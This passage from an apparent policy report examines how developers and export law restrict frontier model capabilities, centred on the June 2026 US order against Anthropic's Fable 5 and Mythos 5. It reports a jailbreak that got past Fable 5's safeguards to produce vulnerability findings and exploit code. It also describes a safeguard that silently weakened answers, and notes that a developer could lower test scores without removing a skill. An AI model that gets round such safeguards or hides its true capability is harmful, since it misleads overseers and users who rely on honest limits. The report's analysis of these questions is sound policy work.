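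It is harder to establish how many harmless requests the filters block. The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions counts dangerous and innocent sessions together, and its average includes customers who never mention biology or security. The 85% cut in biology hand-offs in August is a relative figure, without the rate before or after it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but legitimate requests through its programming interface, but that test counted refusals, so it may well have missed requests that a weaker model answered instead. A regulator would need the share of harmless requests blocked, broken down by type of customer.

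The biology update, which came two months after the launch, shows how much of the early blocking was avoidable. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's blocking rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, took advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The company says waiting for more precise filters would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months, so it released the model with crude ones.

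### Handing requests to a weaker model

When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This is gentler than a refusal, and it gives the developer a fairly clear upper limit on the capability an ordinary user can get. The classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 with the classifiers on was almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8.

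When a developer sends blocked requests to a less capable model, that model's abilities limit the answers users can get. The limit rises whenever the developer substitutes a more capable model. In July 2026, blocked biology requests began going to Opus 5, which beat Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life-science tests. A rule that only requires a hand-off to "a less capable model" would therefore permit more capable answers over time.

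Customers who built their own software on the model had a worse experience at launch than users of Anthropic's app. The programming interface blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, unless the developer had set up a substitute. If a clerk's request to summarize a patient's file was flagged, Anthropic's app would have returned a slightly weaker summary, while a records system built on the same model might have returned an error.

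A developer can also weaken answers without telling anyone. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that did this for requests about building advanced AI systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). The safeguard altered the prompt or the model's internal workings, so that Fable 5 answered these requests less effectively instead of handing them to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected, and according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) the company made the measure visible by 11 June, two days after the launch. Any law on safeguards has good reason to require developers to disclose them, because customers cannot work around a limit they do not know about, and a hospital could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

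### Trusted access

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it also opened the Cyber Verification Program, a trusted access scheme for people who search for vulnerabilities or test defences by attacking them. Members later got a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists more permissive versions of several models, including Mythos.

Those customers have full access to the ability, so protection depends on vetting, monitoring and the security of their accounts. It also depends on the security of the model's weights, which the safeguards do not protect. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but did not believe such states were making this a priority.

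O'Brien and colleagues propose a design that would reduce the damage if a model were stolen. The developer would filter dual-use knowledge out of the training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when working for trusted users. Thieves who took only the weights would get a model without the knowledge. The design relies on the model's ability to use whatever it reads in the prompt, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering. It suits biology better than hacking, because a database can supply facts more easily than skill.

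### Why a narrow cut is hard

All these methods require someone to decide which abilities are dangerous, but the same skills often have both harmful and legitimate uses. Katie Moussouris points out that defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it. Similarly, in biology, manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested that the model had made up for their missing expertise. This ability would help farmers, but Anthropic treated the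 result as the strongest single sign that the model might help people develop new biological weapons, since a shortage of specialists is one of the main obstacles to doing so.

Developers have drawn some workable lines between allowed and blocked tasks by asking who usually needs each task. People who maintain software normally have its source code, the form that programmers write and read, while attackers often have only the compiled binary, the form that computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that the model will look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in binaries. This was the only change from Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often.

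The line between source code and binaries is still only a guess about the user's intentions. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. A likely example is a hospital that depends on an old scanner whose manufacturer never shared the source code. An attacker who targets open-source software, meanwhile, has the source code and can use Opus 5 to search it.

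### Which legal requirements developers can meet

A government can realistically require safeguards on a hosted model. Developers already build classifiers, substitute models and trusted access programs, and they can change these safeguards after release. Anthropic, for example, trained an additional classifier in under three weeks. Without needing new research, a law could also require developers to tell users when their requests trigger a safeguard and to publish how often harmless requests trigger one by mistake.

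No developer can promise that the safeguards will never fail, so a workable standard would specify how long they must withstand skilled attackers, how serious a failure must be to count, and how quickly the developer must repair it. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts, an expectation that a regulator could at least test.

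Whether a developer can comply with a requirement to remove an ability from a model's weights depends on the subject and on when the requirement takes effect. For specialised biological knowledge, filtering the training data looks feasible if the rule is in force before pretraining begins, although the public evidence comes from small models. Current unlearning methods cannot reliably remove the same knowledge from a finished model. The developer could make the model score badly on a test, and the regulator might take that as proof of removal. A sensible rule would require testing whether the knowledge comes back after fine-tuning.

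A developer can probably withhold a model's ability to build full cybersecurity exploits for a while without making it much worse at ordinary programming. But developers cannot currently make a first-rate coding model that is unable to find security flaws. If a legislature required one, developers would have to offer a worse coding model or none at all.

Developers have the fewest options with open-weight models, because classifiers, hand-offs and trusted access all depend on the developer's servers. Before release, the developer can filter the data, withhold some training and train the model to refuse harmful requests. These steps make misuse harder, but how much harder depends on the attacker's money and expertise. If a government believes that an ability would be catastrophic in anyone's hands, and filtering cannot keep it out of the weights, the only requirement that would work is that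 the developer not publish the weights.

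## How export law decides whether an AI model is controlled

US officials have used export control against a general-purpose model, but export control is a poor fit for the health department's case. Export law governs what leaves the country or reaches foreigners inside it, and has no rule limiting what a model sold to an American city can do. It can still affect what the city gets, because a developer that cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones may have to alter or withdraw the product for both, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

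The main US statute on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons and military data under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, with emerging technologies in mind.

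Whether export law controls an AI model depends on five questions. Is the model an item subject to the EAR? Is it on the control list? Has an export happened? Does the recipient, or the recipient's purpose, trigger a licence requirement even if the model is not on the list? Does an exclusion take the model out of the rules altogether? The table gives the likely answers, as of December 2026, for three ways of supplying the same model.

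| Question | Hosted model | Closed weights handed to a customer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an item subject to the EAR? | The weights probably are; the service probably is not | Probably yes | No, once published |
| Is it on the control list? | No | No, since November 2026 | No |
| Has an export happened? | Disputed | Yes, if the file goes abroad or to a foreign national | No longer matters |
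| Can the user or use trigger a licence? | Only if access is an export | Yes | Generally no |
| Does an exclusion apply? | Probably not | No | Yes, for published information |

### What counts as an item

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it. A US model rarely raises doubts about location, but it is often unclear which of the three categories it belongs to. ECRA's definition of technology, as given in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, a program or another technology, whether or not it has a physical form. Technology in this sense is know-how for something else, such as the drawings needed to build a centrifuge.

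Weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run the model without them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. It is less clear whether the model as a whole fits. Mayer Brown, a law firm, describes the June order as the first in which the Commerce Department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order did not identify any controlled item that people need the model to develop, produce or use.

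The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", which almost certainly refers to engineering models rather than AI models. The word appears beside blueprints, drawings and diagrams, and Mayer Brown traces the wording back to at least 1996.

The regulations also use a narrower term, "required", for only the information peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. An aerodynamics textbook may help a missile designer without being required for any particular missile. A general-purpose model is closer to the textbook than to the missile's drawings, though that may change when someone asks it a specific question.

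### The control list and the compute threshold

BIS puts items it considers sensitive on the Commerce Control List and gives each a code that determines which destinations an exporter needs a licence for. A company can usually export an unlisted item without a licence, unless the item is going to an embargoed country, or to a buyer or for a use that other parts of the EAR restrict.

From January 2025 to November 2026, the list had an entry for the weights of advanced general-purpose models, numbered 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology). The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in the AI Diffusion Rule, a rule mostly about chips that the Biden administration issued in its final days. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that threshold was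 about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time.

BIS's control list excluded any model whose weights were already public. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they exceeded the threshold. This second exclusion was a rough test of marginal risk.

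The rule's conditions for the remaining weights varied by country. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a ban on exports to the lowest of three tiers of countries. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the top tier could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. BIS also controlled some weights produced abroad through a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items that depend on US technology (Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*).

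Faegre Drinker describes a new warning sign for US cloud companies that trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. The cloud company was expected to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and to apply for any licence required, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

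All of this was an access limit on a file. The rule did not tell developers to make any model less capable, and its threshold could not have recognised a less capable model if they had made one. Jenner & Block calls the compute figure a proxy for a model's capabilities. A common approximation shows what it leaves out:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶. The formula does not depend on what the text is about. Replacing every document on virology with one on gardening would leave the total the same, although experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model would lose much of its dangerous knowledge. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and therefore the same training compute, but Fable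 5 gives an ordinary user far less help with an attack.

Using compute as a proxy can also miss dangerous models. A rival can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities with much less compute by training on that model's answers, and better training methods reduce the compute required for any given skill.

Regulators like compute because the developer can calculate it before training ends, while a capability test needs a finished model and skilled testers. Compute is therefore a sensible way to choose which models to examine. In September 2024 BIS proposed using the same figure for this milder purpose, to trigger reports from developers, according to the think tank CEPA. Compute is a poor basis for deciding which models to restrict, because a model would still be restricted after its developer removed the dangerous ability.

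The entry never had any practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers not to apply it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though many commentators treated it as dead. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the rule when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. The new rule deals with chips and data centres and does not create a replacement entry for models.

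### Controls on technologies that are not yet listed

BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has decided on a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology. An item in this category normally needs a licence for every destination except Canada. The control lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

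BIS used the category for AI in January 2020 to control a narrow kind of software that trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry described the software's functions in enough detail for most AI companies to see that it did not apply to them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for advanced models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it.

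That would have a clear advantage over a private letter, because every developer could read the entry and rivals with the same abilities would face the same terms. BIS could also define the entry by capability, perhaps by how often a model turns a known flaw into a working exploit. A developer could then escape the control by limiting that capability, which was not possible under the compute threshold. Choosing the test would be hard. The 2020 software had one purpose that officials could describe, while exploit writing is one of thousands of things a general-purpose model can do. A developer might also lower a model's test score without removing the skill.

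Section 4817 of ECRA sets out a procedure for controlling new technologies. The government first identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It must consider how far each technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would limit its spread. It must also hold a public comment period. The Commerce Department then sets controls on these technologies, and it may use interim controls, including notifying an individual company that it needs a licence.

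Cremean applied these factors to AI before the June order and concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which she thought explained why agencies had imposed so few. She recommended keeping any new controls narrow. The case for control is stronger now because models have become much better at attacking software. But foreign development still weighs against it, since strong open-weight models from China are only months behind.

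Interim controls let officials act quickly, but the statute allows them only for technologies that the government has identified under the first step. A company subject to one can therefore reasonably ask when and how the government identified the technology.

### Whether hosted access is an export

A developer that emails a weights file to a customer in Germany has exported it, but sharing the file within the United States can also count as an export. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are exempt. A city that held a closed weights file could therefore make a deemed export to India by letting an Indian analyst on a work visa open it.

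Most customers never receive such a file. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that, with a hosted model, only access to the capability crosses the border. The June order still required a licence for that access.

For years BIS had told companies the opposite. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service outside the EAR. A 2011 opinion dealt with cloud companies' foreign staff, and a 2014 opinion dealt with software offered through the cloud. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's consistent position was that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the order came.

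The wording of the deemed export rule also favours the companies. The rule requires a "release", and BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

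The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, since enough answers may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule leaves object code out. This is a good but incomplete answer, since rivals have tried distillation on a large scale. The government's argument might work against an account that sends millions of systematic questions, but it hardly applies to a clerk summarising forty patient files.

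The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS a clearer power by extending ECRA to remote access. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government would first have to find that letting people use an item poses a "serious risk" to US security or foreign policy. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The tracking site Policy Soup still listed it there in August.

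Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence, because Congress may only want to remove a doubt. The chip rule of November 2026 is stronger evidence. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power in other countries, and it could have declared that remote use of a chip is an export. Instead it required a licence to export the chips themselves when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply such customers. An owner who starts supplying them later also needs a licence. That approach controls physical goods, and it would not restrict a model that runs on a server in Virginia.

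Ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export of the model under the existing texts. A court could disagree, and BIS can change its definitions by regulation.

### End users, end uses and letters to one company

An item not on the control list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. These catch-all controls, in Part 744 of the EAR, cover, for example, work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and military-intelligence users in certain countries. CEPA noted in 2024 that existing rules let officials block the sale of AI models that assist with weapons.

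Most catch-all rules apply when the exporter knows about the forbidden use, but the seller of a mass-market model knows little about any particular user. BIS can get around this by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for stated exports whether or not it knows of a forbidden use. Alan Rozenshtein explains in Lawfare that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comments that usually precede a new rule. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

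The June order cited section 744.22(b), which allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

A letter under these rules must still cover an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. If hosted access is none of those, a letter cannot cover it, even if the end user raises concerns. The rules apply much more clearly to the sale of a weights file to a suspicious foreign buyer.

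### Why published weights escape

Information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction are generally "published" and therefore outside the EAR. Lawyers often consider this exclusion last, but it reverses the answer to their first question, whether the item is subject to the regulations. Once a developer posts weights on a public site on those terms, neither the control list nor most catch-all rules apply to them.

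A hosted model is different, although according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exclusion for Fable because so many people had access to it. The argument's weakness is that the public could use Fable but not copy it, so customers could pass on only its answers.

Under the exclusion, a developer that guards its weights and filters every request may need a licence, while one that gives the same abilities to everybody does not. That is a strange result for a government worried about dangerous abilities, but the exclusion has decent reasons behind it. Requiring a licence for information that is already public does little to stop its spread and burdens the people who discuss it lawfully. Requiring a licence before publication also raises a free-speech objection.

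BIS wrote the exclusion into its regulations and has narrowed it before. Since 2020, computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm have remained subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could conceivably make a similar exception for weights above some level of danger, but it would achieve little unless it stopped the first upload. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips and data centres that large models need, since a state can at least find them.

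### When the answer is the controlled item

Export law may apply more naturally to a model's outputs than to the model itself. If someone abroad asks a model for the design of a controlled radar part and gets a correct one, technical information has crossed the border, regardless of how one views access to the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such answers, because both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it.

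The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, with help from an expert who had worked on ITAR classifications. The testers asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The test did not establish that the answers were accurate, because nobody built anything from them.

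The exclusion for published information protects the many answers that only repeat what is already public. It offers less protection when a model combines scattered facts into a new design. An answer also does not become "published" just because the model is open to everyone, since the answer goes to one person. The ITAR's version of the exclusion is narrower and depends on specific channels, such as libraries and bookshops.

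The developer is most likely the exporter in such a case. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of the item, and the developer of a hosted model decides who gets access and which filters to install. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if a user obtained the answer with a jailbreak.

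Compliance is very hard. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and whether sharing it requires a licence also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while sending the same text to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export. Because a model cannot reliably determine a user's nationality and location, a developer that wanted to be sure of complying would have to block controlled answers for everyone.

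In this way, export law can limit a model's capabilities even if no official orders it. The health department would lose little if the filter were accurate, because a summary of a patient's file is not information for making a controlled item. But the EAR and ITAR lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and much else, and *Just Security* warns that blanket blocking would severely limit the models' usefulness for legitimate research. It recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account whether foreign models can already give the same answers.

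The Harvard Law Review essay credits Rozenshtein with the idea that a model's individual answers might be technology. That would solve the problem of release, since the user receives the answer, but it would not obviously justify the June order. The order restricted the models themselves, before any answers existed, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

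### The problem for safety testing

Developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons by trying to get dangerous answers from them, and many of the best people for this work are not American. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) shows how the deemed export rule hinders this testing. Proprietary information about producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin can be controlled technology. If an American tester in Washington sends a result containing such information to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the law may treat it as an export to Britain.

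Good test questions, like the model's answers, may contain controlled information. So may the report on the results, and repairing the safeguard sometimes involves such information too. One round of testing might therefore need several authorisations, each taking a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. A developer facing that wait can delay the release, leave foreign experts out of the testing, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

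The problem is smaller for some testers. The EAR let companies share certain biological technology without a licence with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. That covers most of the allied experts developers want to hire. BIS can also approve repeated transfers to the same people for several years. The ITAR are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents, so a conversation about weaponising anthrax could need State Department approval even with a scientist from a close ally.

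The EAR forbid US persons anywhere from providing a service they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons, which worries American testers in particular. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should fall outside this rule, but they want BIS to confirm it.

They want the agencies to keep the controls. Potential liability for what a public model tells foreigners gives developers a reason to test it carefully. They propose clear guidance, faster decisions, and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government to inspect. This is a sensible compromise because a government that wants to limit dangerous abilities needs good evidence of which models have them.

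### The European Union and China

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) also combines a list with a catch-all clause. Annex I lists the items that need authorisation to leave the EU, and as of its 2025 update it did not include general-purpose AI models. CEPA reported in 2024 that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls.

Under Article 4, national authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. The authorities' notice resembles the American is-informed letter, but Article 4 covers particular uses, so it would suit a model sold to a foreign bioweapons programme far better than one that criminals might use to hack hospitals. To control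 the second model, member states would probably have to use Article 9, which lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security.

The EU defines exports more broadly than the United States does, including making software or technology available electronically to people outside its territory. Customers of a hosted model, however, still receive answers, not the software. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so a French city that employs a foreign analyst would usually face no export question. Information in the public domain is mostly exempt, as in the United States.

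China controls exports of civilian know-how mainly through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Exporters need a licence for technologies in the restricted part and may not export those in the prohibited part at all. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including speech-recognition interfaces and systems that recommend content from a user's data. The entry on recommendation systems gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The entries describe what a technology does, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Chinese developers have still continued to publish the weights of strong general-purpose models.

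China also has an Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, with its own list of dual-use items. A catch-all clause lets officials control unlisted goods, technologies and services that endanger national security or might help with weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

### Where the buyer's need counts

In all three systems, an item is usually listed because of what it can do, and officials consider the buyer's reasons later, when they decide whether to grant a licence. A listed machine is still controlled if a hospital wants it for cancer treatment, though the hospital can argue that it should be allowed to buy it. US officials look at the end user and the stated use, and for some items and destinations they start from a presumption of approval or refusal. The EU regulation requires national authorities to consider the intended use and the risk of diversion. Licensing decisions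 under China's Export Control Law also take account of the end user and end use, while decisions under the technology catalogue depend more on whether the export serves Chinese trade, industrial and security policy.

Regulators sometimes exempt ordinary civilian uses in the rule itself. The November 2026 chip rule does not require a licence for computing power that runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because BIS did not think they posed the same threat. A rule on models could likewise exempt summarising medical records, but that exemption would be harder to enforce because a customer's purpose can change with every request.

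The exporter normally applies for the licence, and for a hosted model the exporter is the developer. A health department that only wants summaries does not file an application where it could explain this. If the developer decides that sorting its customers is too difficult and withdraws the model, no licensing officer considers the department's need.

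## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order was the US government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to an advanced AI model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days. When they ended, Anthropic's American and foreign customers got back a version of Fable 5 that blocked slightly more of their work than before.

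### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It had told the government about the Fable launch several times beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said officials had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

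Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get the restricted Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic says it cut off a telecoms company promptly when the government asked. The White House says officials first threatened export controls during that dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

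The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a way to prompt it that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

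Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

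That night Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and he rang Lutnick. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### What the letter required

Lutnick told Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and he warned of criminal and civil penalties. He explained how to apply for a licence but not why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

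The legal grounds he gave were ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies (section 4817(b)(1)) and the EAR's rule on foreign military intelligence (section 744.22(b)).

The second ground for the order is narrower than the order itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" is work on certain listed military items in support of such an organisation. Breaking into a hospital's records system would not obviously count as that kind of work, so the government's better argument was that a military-intelligence end user such as the GRU might get hold of the model, whatever it then did with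 it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern particular buyers that may be involved in weapons work. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, so a nurse in Toronto needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. BIS also reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for Russian military intelligence, but on the regulation's terms it would also have applied to a Canadian hospital.

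### Why Americans lost the models too

The letter did not bar US citizens or permanent residents from using Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough. One nurse on a work visa at a city health department could have put the company in breach. Facing possible criminal penalties, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

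The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that keeping these employees away from a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it. The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. The institute is one of the best outside teams measuring the danger that the order was meant to reduce.

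The order would have done limited damage to a health department that used Fable 5 for summaries. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the department could have gone back to Opus 4.8 and lost only the difference in quality and the time the switch took.

Anthropic might respond differently to a similar order in the future. While the controls were in force, it changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as an effort to comply. If Anthropic could reliably check users' citizenship, American users could keep access to a restricted model, but they would have to prove who they are. This probably would not have satisfied the government in June, given what Lutnick told Amodei about his goal.

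### What the two sides disputed

The largest disagreement was over how much the bypass unlocked. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials believed it opened Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic thought that only routine defensive work had been exposed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities the company had seen demonstrated as few, minor and already known. Anthropic later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration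 of how to exploit one.

If that is right, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at the company's invitation, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

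But the comparison with weaker models addresses only part of the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Someone who holds that view worries about what the model could do without its safeguards, and may see even a small bypass as a sign that a larger one is possible. Whether Amazon's technique could have been extended to serious attacks is a factual question. Anthropic said the technique gave access to no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public record, although officials may have evidence they have not released.

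The charge of recklessness concerns how the company behaved that Friday. Sacks said that Amodei dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". People close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. An official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

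These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic may have been willing to repair the safeguard but not to withdraw the product, and officials spent much of Friday asking for a withdrawal. Anthropic's statement that night objected to "recalling" a model over a narrow jailbreak. An offer to keep selling the model while engineers investigated could well have sounded like a refusal to officials who thought the danger was urgent.

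It is harder to tell which danger the order was meant to address. Lutnick's legal ground was foreign military intelligence, but he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which fits that ground much better than Amazon's report does. On the day of the order, an administration official gave Axios a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

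Each reason calls for a different remedy. A better classifier deals with a jailbreak, but it does not stop a Chinese group from using someone else's Mythos account, which has fewer safeguards. Hardening government networks takes time, and better filters at Anthropic would not speed it up. Without a stated reason, Anthropic could not know what would get the controls lifted.

### How the models came back

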